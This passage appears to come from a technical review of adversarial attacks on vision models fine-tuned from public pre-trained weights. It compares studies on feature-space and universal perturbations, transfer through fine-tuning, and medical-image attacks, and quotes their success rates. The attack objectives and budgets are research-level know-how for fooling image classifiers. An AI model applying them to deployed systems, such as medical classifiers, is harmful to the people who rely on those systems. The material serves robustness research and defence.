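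Abdelkader and colleagues tested the attack on a linear probe trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. An 80-step attack raised its error from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, about half of that increase. The other 22 percentage points came from the directions the attack found, which shows that attacks on the original classes can carry over when they use a larger budget. The researchers did not repeat the label-blind attack from an unrelated ImageNet network, so it is unclear how much of those 22 points came from sharing the exact weights. The paper describes the network as a ResNet50 in one place and a ResNet18 in another, presumably by mistake, since the design requires the attacker and the target to use the same network.

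Later work removes the original classes from the objective too. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, push an image's features as far as possible from their clean value:

minimise cos( f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the public feature extractor, x is the clean image and μ is the average feature vector over a set of other images. The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Without subtracting μ, every pair of images would look similar in some models, because their features share a large component. The search must start from a small random change to x, because the cosine is at its maximum at x and its gradient there is zero.

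For an untargeted attack, the Lipschitz bound gives only the minimum distance the features must move. If an image's own margin is m, moving its features by less than m/(2L) cannot change its label. A larger movement may also fail, because the later layers may be insensitive to its direction. An untargeted attack of this kind therefore lacks the guarantee that a close feature match provides, and its effect has to be measured experimentally.

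### Attacks on vision foundation models

Pulfer and colleagues applied this attack to vision foundation models, large pre-trained networks that developers reuse for many tasks. Most are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and compute a list of features for each patch, plus one for the whole image. The researchers trained small classifiers on top of frozen models and ran 50 iterations of PGD. They held the average change in pixel values to about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale used in ordinary image files.

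One such model was the smallest version of DINOv2, a network that Meta trained without labels. A classifier built on it had 96.3% accuracy on clean images. An attack that pushed the patch features away from their clean values reduced this to 0.1%, while an attack computed using the classifier itself reduced it to 0%. The feature attack also lowered the score of a segmentation system, which labels every pixel, from 81.4 to 11.6 when that system used the same frozen model. An attack designed for segmentation did slightly more damage to that task but left the classifier with 40.6% accuracy.

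Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, added a second objective. Transformers use attention weights to decide how much each patch draws on every other patch. The attack pushes these weights away from their clean pattern while also displacing the final features. (As printed, the formula for the features would pull them back towards their clean values, so a working version needs the opposite sign.)

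With a perturbation budget of only 2/255, the combined attack fooled three vision transformers on 97.4% to 98.4% of ImageNet-style images. PGD, which needs the correct label, fooled them on 99.8% to 100%. Displacing the features alone worked on at least 96.5%, so attacking attention as well added little for classification. It mattered more for segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on where things are in the image.

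Silva and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without fine-tuning by comparing it with written class names. At 8/255, the attack reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0% on 1,000 ImageNet photographs without using the class names. Two query-based black-box attacks left accuracy above 40%. In all these tests the pre-trained model was unchanged, so no drift could weaken the attack.

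Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, returned to feature matching. They train a generator network to produce a perturbation for any image in one pass, without a separate optimisation for each. The generator learns to give every altered image the same features as one "threat image" chosen by the attacker. Wang and colleagues had reported targeted attacks eight years earlier, although Lei and colleagues describe theirs as the first on pre-trained encoders. Their attack is new in that the attacker need not know the target task. Not knowing the task also limits the attacker's control. If the threat image is an elephant, every altered picture gets the same label as the elephant, but if the classifier has no elephant class, the attacker may not know what that label is.

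Lei and colleagues tested ten ResNet18 feature extractors, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different method. When the attacker and the developer both used CIFAR-10, the classifier gave nearly every altered image the threat image's label. When the attacker trained the generator on CIFAR-10 but the developer's classifier recognised animals in larger photographs, the success rate averaged 60.83% and ranged from 21.20% to 98.25%. On a balanced ten-class dataset, the success rate would be about 10% even with unaltered images, because a tenth of them belong to the target class.

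Replacing straight-line distance with cosine distance reduced the attack's success from 100% to 0% on two of the CIFAR-10 extractors. This may be because the Lipschitz bound requires the features to be close in straight-line distance, and two feature lists can point in the same direction, giving a small cosine distance, while being far apart. Lei and colleagues give no numerical budget for these tests, so their success rates are not comparable with results at 2/255 or 8/255.

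### How much fine-tuning protects a model

The drift bound predicts that an attack will weaken as fine-tuning moves the features. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) nevertheless assumes that attacks made on public models keep working after fine-tuning. Pulfer and colleagues tested this in a way that avoids the confusion in the four-task table. They adapted three foundation models to ImageNet by different methods and attacked every version with examples made on the public original. One method was LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains small additional matrices beside them. The table gives accuracy under the feature attack on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

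| Pre-trained model | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Each row compares adaptation methods on the same dataset and pre-trained model. LoRA gave almost no protection, while full fine-tuning prevented most of the damage. Because the dataset stays the same, this is better evidence than the four-task comparison that changing the copied weights can defeat the attack.

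The protection was less complete against an attacker who knew the task. Pulfer and colleagues also made adversarial examples with an ImageNet classifier trained on the public model. These reduced the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned MAE and MSN models to 77.1% and 75.7%, about 9 to 10 percentage points lower than under the feature attack. The attacker's classes here matched the developer's, unlike in the experiment where standard attacks almost never carried over.

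Lei and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned all the weights of six of their feature extractors on STL10, a small set of everyday photographs. Targeted attacks still had average success rates between 84.26% and 100%, depending on the extractor. They argue that the weights changed very little because they were already close to their final values, though they do not report how far the features moved. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for one fully fine-tuned model that stayed vulnerable in their platform tests after a short training run at a low learning rate.

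Drift could plausibly explain both results. ImageNet has over a million training images, and full fine-tuning on it can change a model considerably, whereas a short run on a small dataset may leave the features nearly unchanged. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in architecture, attack and probably budget. Still, a developer's statement that a model was "fully fine-tuned" is not enough to judge the risk. Measuring the drift directly and testing the model against attacks computed from the original weights would be more informative.

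### Whether the attacker needs the right model

Several of these studies also ran the control that a claim about the public weights needs: attacks made on a different pre-trained model.

Attacks on foundation models were usually much less effective when the attacker used a different model from the target's. Pulfer and colleagues tried many pairings among 18 models and found that transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern, though it was more likely between different sizes of the same model. Silva and colleagues attacked CLIP on matching photographs with captions and made its top result wrong about 99% of the time. The same method fooled three other image-and-text models in only 2.4% to 10.8% of cases.

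*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested detectors that distinguish real photographs from synthetic ones, all built on frozen public models, and found that attacks transferred better from DINOv2 than to it. Attacks made on DINOv2 fooled detectors based on CLIP 31% of the time and those based on Swin, another transformer, 28% of the time. Attacks made on other models fooled detectors based on DINOv2 only 8% to 10% of the time.

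The small feature extractors that Lei and colleagues used are an exception. They trained generators on four of the extractors and tested each generator on eight others. Success averaged between 56% and 81%, compared with 100% on the generator's own extractor, and individual pairings ranged from 3.61% to 99.87%. All the extractors had the same architecture and were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, which probably gave many of them similar features. Having the exact weights still helped, but much of the attack's success was ordinary transferability. Hiding the name of the pre-trained model would offer little protection in that setting, because an attacker could often succeed with a similar one.

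## Repeating the test on other datasets

A loss of robustness on photographs of cats and dogs may not appear on cars, letters or X-rays. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with controls trained from scratch on seven target datasets. Six are existing collections: Pets, NICO (animals and vehicles in varied settings), Flowers, Cars, Food and CIFAR-10. The researchers made the seventh, Alphabet, by shifting images of the 26 letters and adding random noise. It has 1,000 training images and 200 test images per letter.

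They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset in three ways: from random weights, by linear probing (which they call partial fine-tuning) and by full fine-tuning. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.5.

| Target dataset | From scratch | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62% → 40.23% | 86.45% → 3.38% | 89.78% → 15.70% |
| NICO | 81.29% → 53.45% | 91.03% → 10.34% | 94.27% → 28.33% |
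| Flowers | 61.29% → 55.96% | 87.98% → 8.23% | 91.98% → 27.86% |
| Cars | 74.54% → 53.61% | 41.90% → 0.12% | 81.25% → 18.57% |
| Food | 74.52% → 28.24% | 58.59% → 0.74% | 78.93% → 22.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% → 57.33% | 78.48% → 0.00% | 95.54% → 1.34% |
| Alphabet | 100.00% → 99.92% | 59.60% → 0.00% | 99.94% → 2.90% |

Under this attack, the from-scratch control did better than both fine-tuned models on every dataset. Its lead over full fine-tuning ranged from 6 percentage points on Food to 97 on Alphabet. Linear probing was the least robust method on all seven datasets, which makes sense if the weakness lies in the copied features, because a linear probe keeps all of them. Full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, was only slightly better than linear probing on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet.

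Those two datasets give the clearest comparison, because the control and the fully fine-tuned model had almost the same accuracy on clean images. Pre-training did not improve that accuracy, and it removed nearly all resistance to the attack. Zhang and colleagues compare the result to a poisoned model, although nobody planted the weakness.

### The size of the budget

The Alphabet results support reading the budget of 0.5 as half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. If pixels ranged from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 could turn every letter into the same grey square, yet the from-scratch model kept 99.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. The attack was working, since it reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy to zero.

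An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so the smallest change it can record is twice this budget. The main results therefore measure how sensitive the models are, and do not describe an attack that someone could carry out by uploading a picture.

### Results under stronger attacks

Single-step FGSM did more damage than ten-step PGD on five of the seven from-scratch models, the same warning sign seen on Pets. Among the fully fine-tuned models, this happened only on Food. The comparison under PGD therefore made the controls look more robust than they were.

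Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack at the same budget, and with PGD at a budget four times as large:

| Target dataset | AutoAttack at 0.5, from scratch | AutoAttack at 0.5, fine-tuned | PGD at 2.0, from scratch | PGD at 2.0, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 5.61% | 1.04% | 5.45% | 0.00% |
| NICO | 13.06% | 5.57% | 3.89% | 0.08% |
| Flowers | 3.48% | 11.35% | 39.31% | 0.24% |
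| Cars | 3.46% | 2.46% | 6.90% | 0.00% |
| Food | 2.45% | 0.20% | 0.61% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.61% | 0.41% | 1.14% | 0.00% |
| Alphabet | 99.69% | 0.00% | 95.73% | 0.00% |

Under AutoAttack, the control's accuracy lead over the fine-tuned model shrank to less than 8 percentage points on Pets, NICO, Cars and Food. It stayed large only on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet. On Flowers, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the control, at 11.35% against 3.48%. The paper nevertheless states that the fine-tuned models were less accurate under every attack.

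The Flowers reversal deserves more weight than the original 28-point lead because PGD clearly failed on the Flowers control. PGD left the control with 39.31% accuracy even at four times the budget at which AutoAttack reduced it to 3.48%. The decline ratio gives the same ranking, with AutoAttack removing 94.3% of the control's clean accuracy and 87.7% of the fine-tuned model's.

The second exception matters much less. Under FGSM with a budget of 2.0, the fine-tuned Food model scored 4.97% and the control 4.29%. PGD at the same budget reduced both to below 1%, with the control slightly ahead, so FGSM had missed most of the available adversarial examples.

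A budget of 2.0 is large enough for the perturbation to survive in an image file. At that budget, PGD left the from-scratch models with less than 7% accuracy on five of the seven datasets. Training from scratch would have given a developer almost no practical protection on those five, and on Pets it would have lowered clean accuracy by 29 points. The control remained robust on Alphabet, where training on noisy images may have made the network ignore small pixel changes. The fine-tuned model trained on the same images and still failed, so the difference must have come from its starting weights.

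### Non-robust features

Zhang and colleagues blame the loss of robustness on non-robust features that the fine-tuned model inherits from the pre-trained one. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) defines a useful feature for class c as any function of the image x that correlates with membership of that class. An attacker adds δ*, the perturbation within the budget that raises the model's loss most. A feature is robust if its value on x + δ* still correlates with class c, and non-robust if the value now correlates with a different class.

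Suppose that a classifier separates cats from dogs using ear shape and fur texture. Ear shape has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.1. Texture has the value +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.3. Both features identify every clean image correctly. A model that adds ear shape to ten times texture gives a cat a score of 1 + 2 = 3. Under attack, the score becomes

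0.9 + 10 × (−0.1) = −0.1

and the cat becomes a "dog". A model that used only ear shape would still score the cat at 0.9. Texture is a non-robust feature here: it helps on clean images, and the attacker can reverse it.

Real networks have no such labelled features, so Ilyas and colleagues devised an indirect test in 2019. Mouton and colleagues applied it to five collections of small medical images:

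1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, choose a class at random and alter the image within a budget of 4/255 until the classifier outputs that class.
3. Give the altered image the randomly chosen class as its label.
4. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with wrong labels. The labels are random, so nothing recognisable in the images helps predict them, and the new classifier can learn only from the patterns that the attack added. It still reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The non-robust patterns therefore carry information about the diagnosis.

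Mouton and colleagues used adversarial training to discourage the networks from relying on such patterns, and clean accuracy on the tissue images fell from 88.55% to 76.08%.

None of their networks started from pre-trained weights, so the non-robust features came from the medical images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, every normally trained network had at most 0.04% accuracy. Failure at this perturbation size is therefore not evidence that a fine-tuned medical classifier inherited its vulnerability.

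### Tracing the features to the pre-trained model

If target data can also supply non-robust features, a tester needs a way to tell where a model's came from. Zhang and colleagues first compared the networks' internal responses using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of neurons in two networks whose responses to the same images rise and fall together. On most of the datasets, the fine-tuned model resembled the pre-trained model more than it did the from-scratch control. This is unsurprising because fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, and it does not show whether the shared features are the non-robust ones.

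Their better evidence comes from universal adversarial perturbations. An ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation v is a single pattern that an attacker can add to almost any image x, so that the model gives most of the results the same chosen label:

prediction(x + v) = target class, for most x

Zhang and colleagues used a generator network to make such patterns for the Alphabet models. The pattern for the from-scratch model contained recognisable strokes of the target letter. The pattern for the fine-tuned model looked like noise, yet when they fed it to the model without a letter underneath, the model classified it as an "A" with 100% confidence. The pattern is therefore a feature that the fine-tuned model treats as evidence for "A", though a person would not.

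They then tried the patterns made for each of the two finished models on versions of that model saved earlier in training. The fine-tuned model was vulnerable from the first batches. It had barely been trained on the letters by then, so the weakness was probably already in the weights it started with.

A third experiment tested this directly by computing universal perturbations on the pre-trained ImageNet model and adding them to images from the other target datasets. The perturbations clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but barely affected the from-scratch controls. Each fine-tuned model had the same architecture and target data as its control, so the pre-trained weights are the likely source of the weakness. The result also matters for security, because an attacker can compute such a perturbation once from a public model and reuse it on any number of images.

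The experiment does not rule out that the fine-tuned model is sensitive to every kind of disturbance, which would also make it lose more accuracy than its control. A tester could check this by shuffling the perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. If the shuffled version did little harm, the damage must depend on the specific features that the pre-trained model shares with the fine-tuned one. Testing a perturbation made on an independently trained ImageNet network would show whether the attacker needs the pre-trained model's exact weights.

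### Distance between the source and target data

The loss of robustness varied a great deal between the seven datasets, and Zhang and colleagues looked for a reason in how far each one lies from ImageNet. They measured this with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The calculation passes images from both datasets through the pre-trained model, then searches a set of functions for the one whose average differs most between the two lists of features:

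MMD = max over J of [ average of J(source features) − average of J(target features) ]

Suppose there are only two functions to choose from, one that reads feature 1 and one that reads feature 2. If feature 1 averages 0.6 on the source data and 0.5 on the target data, the difference is 0.1. If feature 2 averages 0.9 and 0.4, the difference is 0.5. The MMD is the larger difference, 0.5. The usual method searches a far larger set of functions, so it can also distinguish datasets whose features have the same averages but are spread out differently.

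The paper reports that datasets further from ImageNet had higher decline ratios after fine-tuning, but seven points are few for such a claim. With seven points, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and even a measured correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true one anywhere between about 0.46 and 0.99.

The points are also unevenly spread. The next table gives the decline ratios of the fully fine-tuned models under PGD, along with two other calculations from the same results. "Excess decline" is the fine-tuned model's decline ratio minus the control's, in percentage points.

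| Target dataset | Gain in clean accuracy | Decline ratio, PGD | Excess decline, PGD | Excess decline, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | +29.2 points | 82.5% | 48.9 | 8.1 |
| NICO | +13.0 | 69.9% | 35.7 | 10.2 |
| Flowers | +30.7 | 69.7% | 61.0 | −6.7 |
| Cars | +6.7 | 77.1% | 49.1 | 1.6 |
| Food | +4.4 | 71.7% | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.1 | 98.6% | 58.7 | 19.1 |
| Alphabet | −0.1 | 97.1% | 97.0 | 99.7 |

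Five datasets have decline ratios between 70% and 83%, while CIFAR-10 and Alphabet are close to 100%. Any correlation between decline ratio and distance from ImageNet depends heavily on those two, which also differ from the rest in other ways. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny images and Alphabet of synthetic letters, and a network can learn both well from scratch. Any of these properties might explain their higher ratios.

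A more serious problem is that the decline ratio measures all of a fine-tuned model's fragility, including what a model trained from scratch would also have. Flowers has the lowest decline ratio in the table but the second-highest excess under PGD, and its excess under AutoAttack is negative. Distance from ImageNet could therefore be a good predictor of a fine-tuned model's total fragility but a poor predictor of how much of it was inherited.

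A more convincing test would use many more datasets, chosen in advance to be near to or far from the source data. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a selection closer to this. Its source collection, ImageNet-21k, already covers birds and dogs, and its targets include 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 22,000 of 120 dog breeds. The targets also include Caltech256, which has 256 varied classes, and DomainNet, which tests a model on a different domain from the one it was trained on. John and Behmanush also found that robustness differed between target datasets, but they had no from-scratch controls to show how much of the difference was inherited.

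### Changing the source dataset

The source dataset may matter as well as the target. Zhang and colleagues compared source datasets, including ImageNet's animal classes and CIFAR-10, and report that fine-tuned models were generally less robust when the source task was difficult or the model's capacity was limited. They argue that a network without enough capacity for a hard task relies more on non-robust features, which fine-tuning then carries over to an easier task that doesn't need them.

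This would explain why the model fine-tuned on Alphabet was so vulnerable. A network can recognise letters from their strokes alone, but this model had inherited features for distinguishing a thousand kinds of object. The comparison between ImageNet's animals and CIFAR-10 does less to separate difficulty from other causes, because the two also differ in image size and subject matter. Merging the labels into fewer, broader classes would make the task easier without changing the source images.

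### Medical images

Medical images look very little like ImageNet's photographs, so they are a good test of whether these findings hold more widely. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) studied three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, finding 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and finding cancer in lymph node tissue. For each task, they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 from both ImageNet weights and random weights.

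This experiment tested whether attacks transfer between models, whereas the seven-dataset comparison tested white-box robustness. The attacker had no access to the target model's internals and could not query it. Instead, the attacker trained a substitute model on the same medical images, used FGSM and PGD to make adversarial examples against the substitute, and passed them to the target.

The budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.6 steps out of 255. The researchers chose it by eye as the largest budget at which the perturbations still looked subtle on all three kinds of image, though they were most noticeable on X-rays. They also ran the shuffling control described above. On retinal photographs, FGSM reduced the score of randomly initialised models from 0.86 to 0.44, while the same perturbations with their pixels shuffled reduced it only to 0.85.

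These scores are AUCs, where an AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. The table averages over both attacks and both architectures.

| Target model | Stand-in model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
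| Random start | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained | Random start, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random start | Random start, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random start | Random start, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

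Bortsova and colleagues compared pairs of pre-trained models with pairs of randomly initialised ones. Pre-training made attacks transfer better for retinal photographs and X-rays but worse for lymph-node tissue, where the pre-trained pair kept an AUC of 0.61 under attack and the random pair 0.41.

A different pair of rows compares attacks on a pre-trained target using a stand-in built from either the same public weights or random ones. The public weights made the attack stronger on all three tasks, reducing the AUC to 0.00 instead of 0.80 for retinas, 0.31 instead of 0.55 for X-rays and 0.61 instead of 0.71 for lymph nodes. Pre-training made the lymph-node model harder to attack overall, but starting from the same weights still helped the attacker.

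On retinal photographs, pre-training helped attacks transfer even between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which cannot share weights. These attacks reduced the AUC to 0.24 when both models were pre-trained, compared with 0.55 when both were randomly initialised. Training on ImageNet apparently gave the two architectures similar weaknesses. The effect disappeared on lymph node images.

The researchers noticed that attacks transferred best where pre-training had improved clean performance most. The improvement was 0.08 for retinal images, 0.03 for X-rays and zero for lymph node images. They suggest that a model which benefits more from ImageNet features also retains more of them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks.

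The seven-dataset results do not follow the same rule. Pre-training did not improve clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, yet those were the datasets where fine-tuning most reduced robustness to AutoAttack. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one concerns how easily attacks transfer between models, while the seven-dataset results concern how well a model resists an attack on its own gradients. But a tester who sees no improvement in clean accuracy from pre-training cannot conclude that the model inherited no weakness.

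The lymph-node result also changed with the training set. In a further experiment, Bortsova and colleagues cut each target model's training set to about a tenth of its earlier size, leaving 3,906 retinal photographs, 3,989 X-rays or 14,892 tissue images. They trained the attacker's stand-in model on a separate set of images.

Pre-training was now a slight disadvantage: attacks between pre-trained models with the same architecture reduced the lymph-node AUC from 0.79 to 0.73, while attacks between randomly initialised models reduced it only from 0.81 to 0.78. The experiment changed both the amount of training data and the overlap with the attacker's data, so it cannot show which caused the reversal.

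The contrast was much larger for retinal photographs. The attack reduced the pre-trained model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13, but the randomly initialised model's only from 0.61 to 0.60. With so few training images, though, the randomly initialised model was not much better than guessing even before the attack. A hospital with 4,000 photographs would have had to choose between a useful classifier that an outsider could attack through public weights and a resistant one that could barely detect the disease.

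## Repeating the test on other architectures and pre-training methods

Tests on other architectures can examine whether fine-tuned models of every design are vulnerable, and whether an attack computed on one pre-trained model works on a classifier built from a different one. A tester can answer the first question by attacking each model using its own gradients. The second needs separate evidence, because a network can fail badly under attacks made for it and still withstand attacks made for another network.

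### Larger networks in one family

Zhang and colleagues took five ResNet-type networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on their seven datasets. Two of the networks are WideResNets, which have more channels in each layer than ordinary ResNets. The table gives averages over the datasets under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.5.

| Pre-trained model | Size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Decline ratio |
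|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 42.7 MB | 90.24% | 16.71% | 81.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.1 MB | 92.36% | 21.07% | 78.11% |
| ResNet-101 | 162.8 MB | 92.58% | 23.43% | 75.53% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 255.4 MB | 92.91% | 26.73% | 72.01% |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 477.0 MB | 93.01% | 29.64% | 69.12% |

The decline ratio fell by about 12 percentage points as network size increased elevenfold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger pre-trained model passes on less of its adversarial vulnerability because it has the capacity to classify ImageNet images using fewer non-robust features.

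The table cannot show whether the inherited weakness depends on network size, because it has no from-scratch control at each size. Larger networks may be more robust whether or not they are pre-trained, so the inherited part of the weakness could be the same in all five networks. The only published control, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, averaged 55.5% robust accuracy over the same datasets. Even the largest fine-tuned network did much worse under this attack than that small control.

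It is also unclear whether larger networks would still be more robust under a stronger attack. On the fine-tuned ResNet-18, AutoAttack cut the average robust accuracy from 16.7% to 3.0%. That drop is slightly larger than the 13-point gap between the smallest and largest networks, and Zhang and colleagues did not publish AutoAttack results for the other four. All five networks also belong to one family, so the trend is weak evidence about transformers.

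### Supervised and self-supervised pre-training

The ImageNet weights in that comparison came from supervised training, in which every photograph has a label. Many newer public models come from self-supervised training, which uses no labels. A common method gives the network two altered copies of a photograph and trains it to produce similar features for both.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised models with a supervised one. All eight are ResNet-50 networks trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. The researchers attacked each model on ImageNet, then trained linear probes on other datasets, including ones of aircraft, cars, flowers and food, and attacked the resulting classifiers. The table gives clean accuracy, then average accuracy across all the attacks.

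| Pre-training method | ImageNet | Other datasets, linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% → 40.5% | 80.5% → 40.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% → 36.5% | 80.3% → 37.8% |
| VICReg | 71.3% → 37.0% | 79.9% → 37.7% |
| BYOL | 74.6% → 38.9% | 78.7% → 36.6% |
| DINO | 75.3% → 34.2% | 80.7% → 35.6% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% → 32.1% | 73.1% → 33.0% |
| SwAV | 75.3% → 32.6% | 79.2% → 32.4% |
| Supervised | 76.1% → 34.5% | 74.6% → 31.2% |

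On ImageNet, three of the seven self-supervised models (DINO, SimCLR and SwAV) had slightly lower accuracy under attack than the supervised model, although the paper states that self-supervised models were consistently more robust there. On the other datasets, all seven did better than the supervised model, by 1 to 9 points. Part of this advantage comes from higher clean accuracy, and SwAV lost a slightly larger fraction of its accuracy than the supervised model did.

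These averages also make a model look more robust than a worst-case score such as AutoAttack's would, because an image that the model classifies correctly under weak attacks but not strong ones still counts partly toward the average.

The ranking changes with the attack and the adaptation method. Under single-step FGSM, the supervised model had the most robust linear probe on CIFAR-10, with 42.8% accuracy, and SwAV had the least robust, with 19.4%. After full fine-tuning, the order reversed, with SwAV at 79.9% accuracy and the supervised model at 62.3%, the lowest of the eight. A developer who plans to update every layer should therefore not choose a pre-trained model by the robustness of its linear probe.

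### Which weaknesses persist through fine-tuning

Çağatan and colleagues also tested whether the models that were most fragile on ImageNet were still the most fragile after adaptation. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. They calculated it separately for attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image and for universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image.

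| Adaptation method | New perturbation for each image | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Full fine-tuning apparently reordered the models' robustness ranking against individually computed attacks but not against universal ones. This fits the earlier experiment, in which universal perturbations made on an ImageNet model damaged models fine-tuned from it but hardly affected controls trained from scratch. The result is also evidence of inheritance without such a control, because the eight models had the same architecture and target data, so any lasting difference between them must come mainly from their pre-trained weights.

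However, eight models are too few to estimate correlations precisely. A measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value between about −0.6 and 0.8, which overlaps with the range for a measured correlation of 0.88, about 0.5 upwards.

Training method had a large effect even within one line of models. The first version of MoCo lost 71% of its ImageNet accuracy under attack, the second 52% and the third 46%. Çağatan and colleagues credit most of the improvement from the first version to the second to layers that MoCo's developers added after the feature extractor during pre-training. Longer training mattered less. It improved robustness to individually computed attacks by only about one point, and raised accuracy under universal perturbations from 33% to 40% for SwAV and from 41% to 48% for MoCoV3.

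### Convolutional networks and transformers

ResNets are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Researchers disagree about whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. According to Silva and colleagues, some argue that convolutional networks depend more on fine, high-frequency detail, which small perturbations can easily alter, while others have found that the two are similarly robust when trained in the same way.

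Çağatan and colleagues' results suggest that the question has no general answer. They had transformer versions of two self-supervised models and compared the loss of ImageNet accuracy under attack:

| Pre-training method | ResNet-50 | Transformer of similar size | Larger transformer (ViT-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 55% | not stated | 42% |
| MoCoV3 | 46% | 61% | 51% |

DINO did better with a ViT-B transformer than with a ResNet-50, but MoCoV3 did worse. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters, so size may explain some of DINO's improvement, but it cannot explain MoCoV3's worse result. These figures are for the pre-trained models on ImageNet, and fine-tuning could change them.

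No transformer in these studies was robust in absolute terms. In Silva and colleagues' tests, a single FGSM step with a perturbation budget of 2/255 fooled three versions of the vision transformer on at least 99.7% of images.

### 352 classifiers from 21 pre-trained models

Arakelyan and colleagues conducted the broadest study of architecture and pre-training together. Their 21 pre-trained models cover five architectures: AlexNet (an early convolutional network), ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two small transformers, DeiT and XCiT. The models come from nine self-supervised training methods. Some of these are old and simple, such as colorisation, in which the network learns to predict the colours of a black-and-white photograph, and jigsaw training, in which it learns to reassemble shuffled pieces of an image.

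The researchers adapted each pre-trained model to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Pets and Flowers in four ways, by updating all the layers or freezing the pre-trained ones, and by adding one new classification layer or three. That makes 16 classifiers per model, or 336 for the 21 models the paper lists. The paper reports 352, which implies one more pre-trained model.

Each classifier then served as a target, with the other classifiers built on the same pre-trained model as the attacker's stand-ins. Each stand-in represented an attacker who knew some facts about the target's training and had guessed others wrongly. For example, it might match the target's dataset but not its tuning method. The paper reports about 20,000 comparisons. The 16 classifiers built on each pre-trained model give 240 ordered pairs, or roughly 5,000 across all the pre-trained models, so the total probably includes several attacks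 on each pair. Claims about pre-training methods or architectures are still based on only 21 pre-trained models.

### Results by pre-trained model

The next table shows selected results, averaged over the tuning methods. Each figure is the share of all test images that the target misclassified after the attack.

| Pre-trained model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, colorisation | 88.97% | 98.96% | 24.91% | 49.94% |
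| ResNet-50, colorisation | 89.86% | 98.07% | 24.91% | 50.12% |
| AlexNet, DeepCluster V2 | 49.59% | 64.38% | 27.15% | 44.52% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 51.57% | 65.91% | 30.26% | 44.12% |
| ResNet-101, SimCLR | 55.09% | 70.34% | 28.54% | 47.12% |
| ResNet-50, NPID | 58.37% | 80.39% | 49.77% | 48.42% |
| XCiT-Small, DINO | 49.46% | 64.84% | 27.19% | 46.76% |
| DeiT-Small, DINO | 63.37% | 85.08% | 26.56% | 47.26% |

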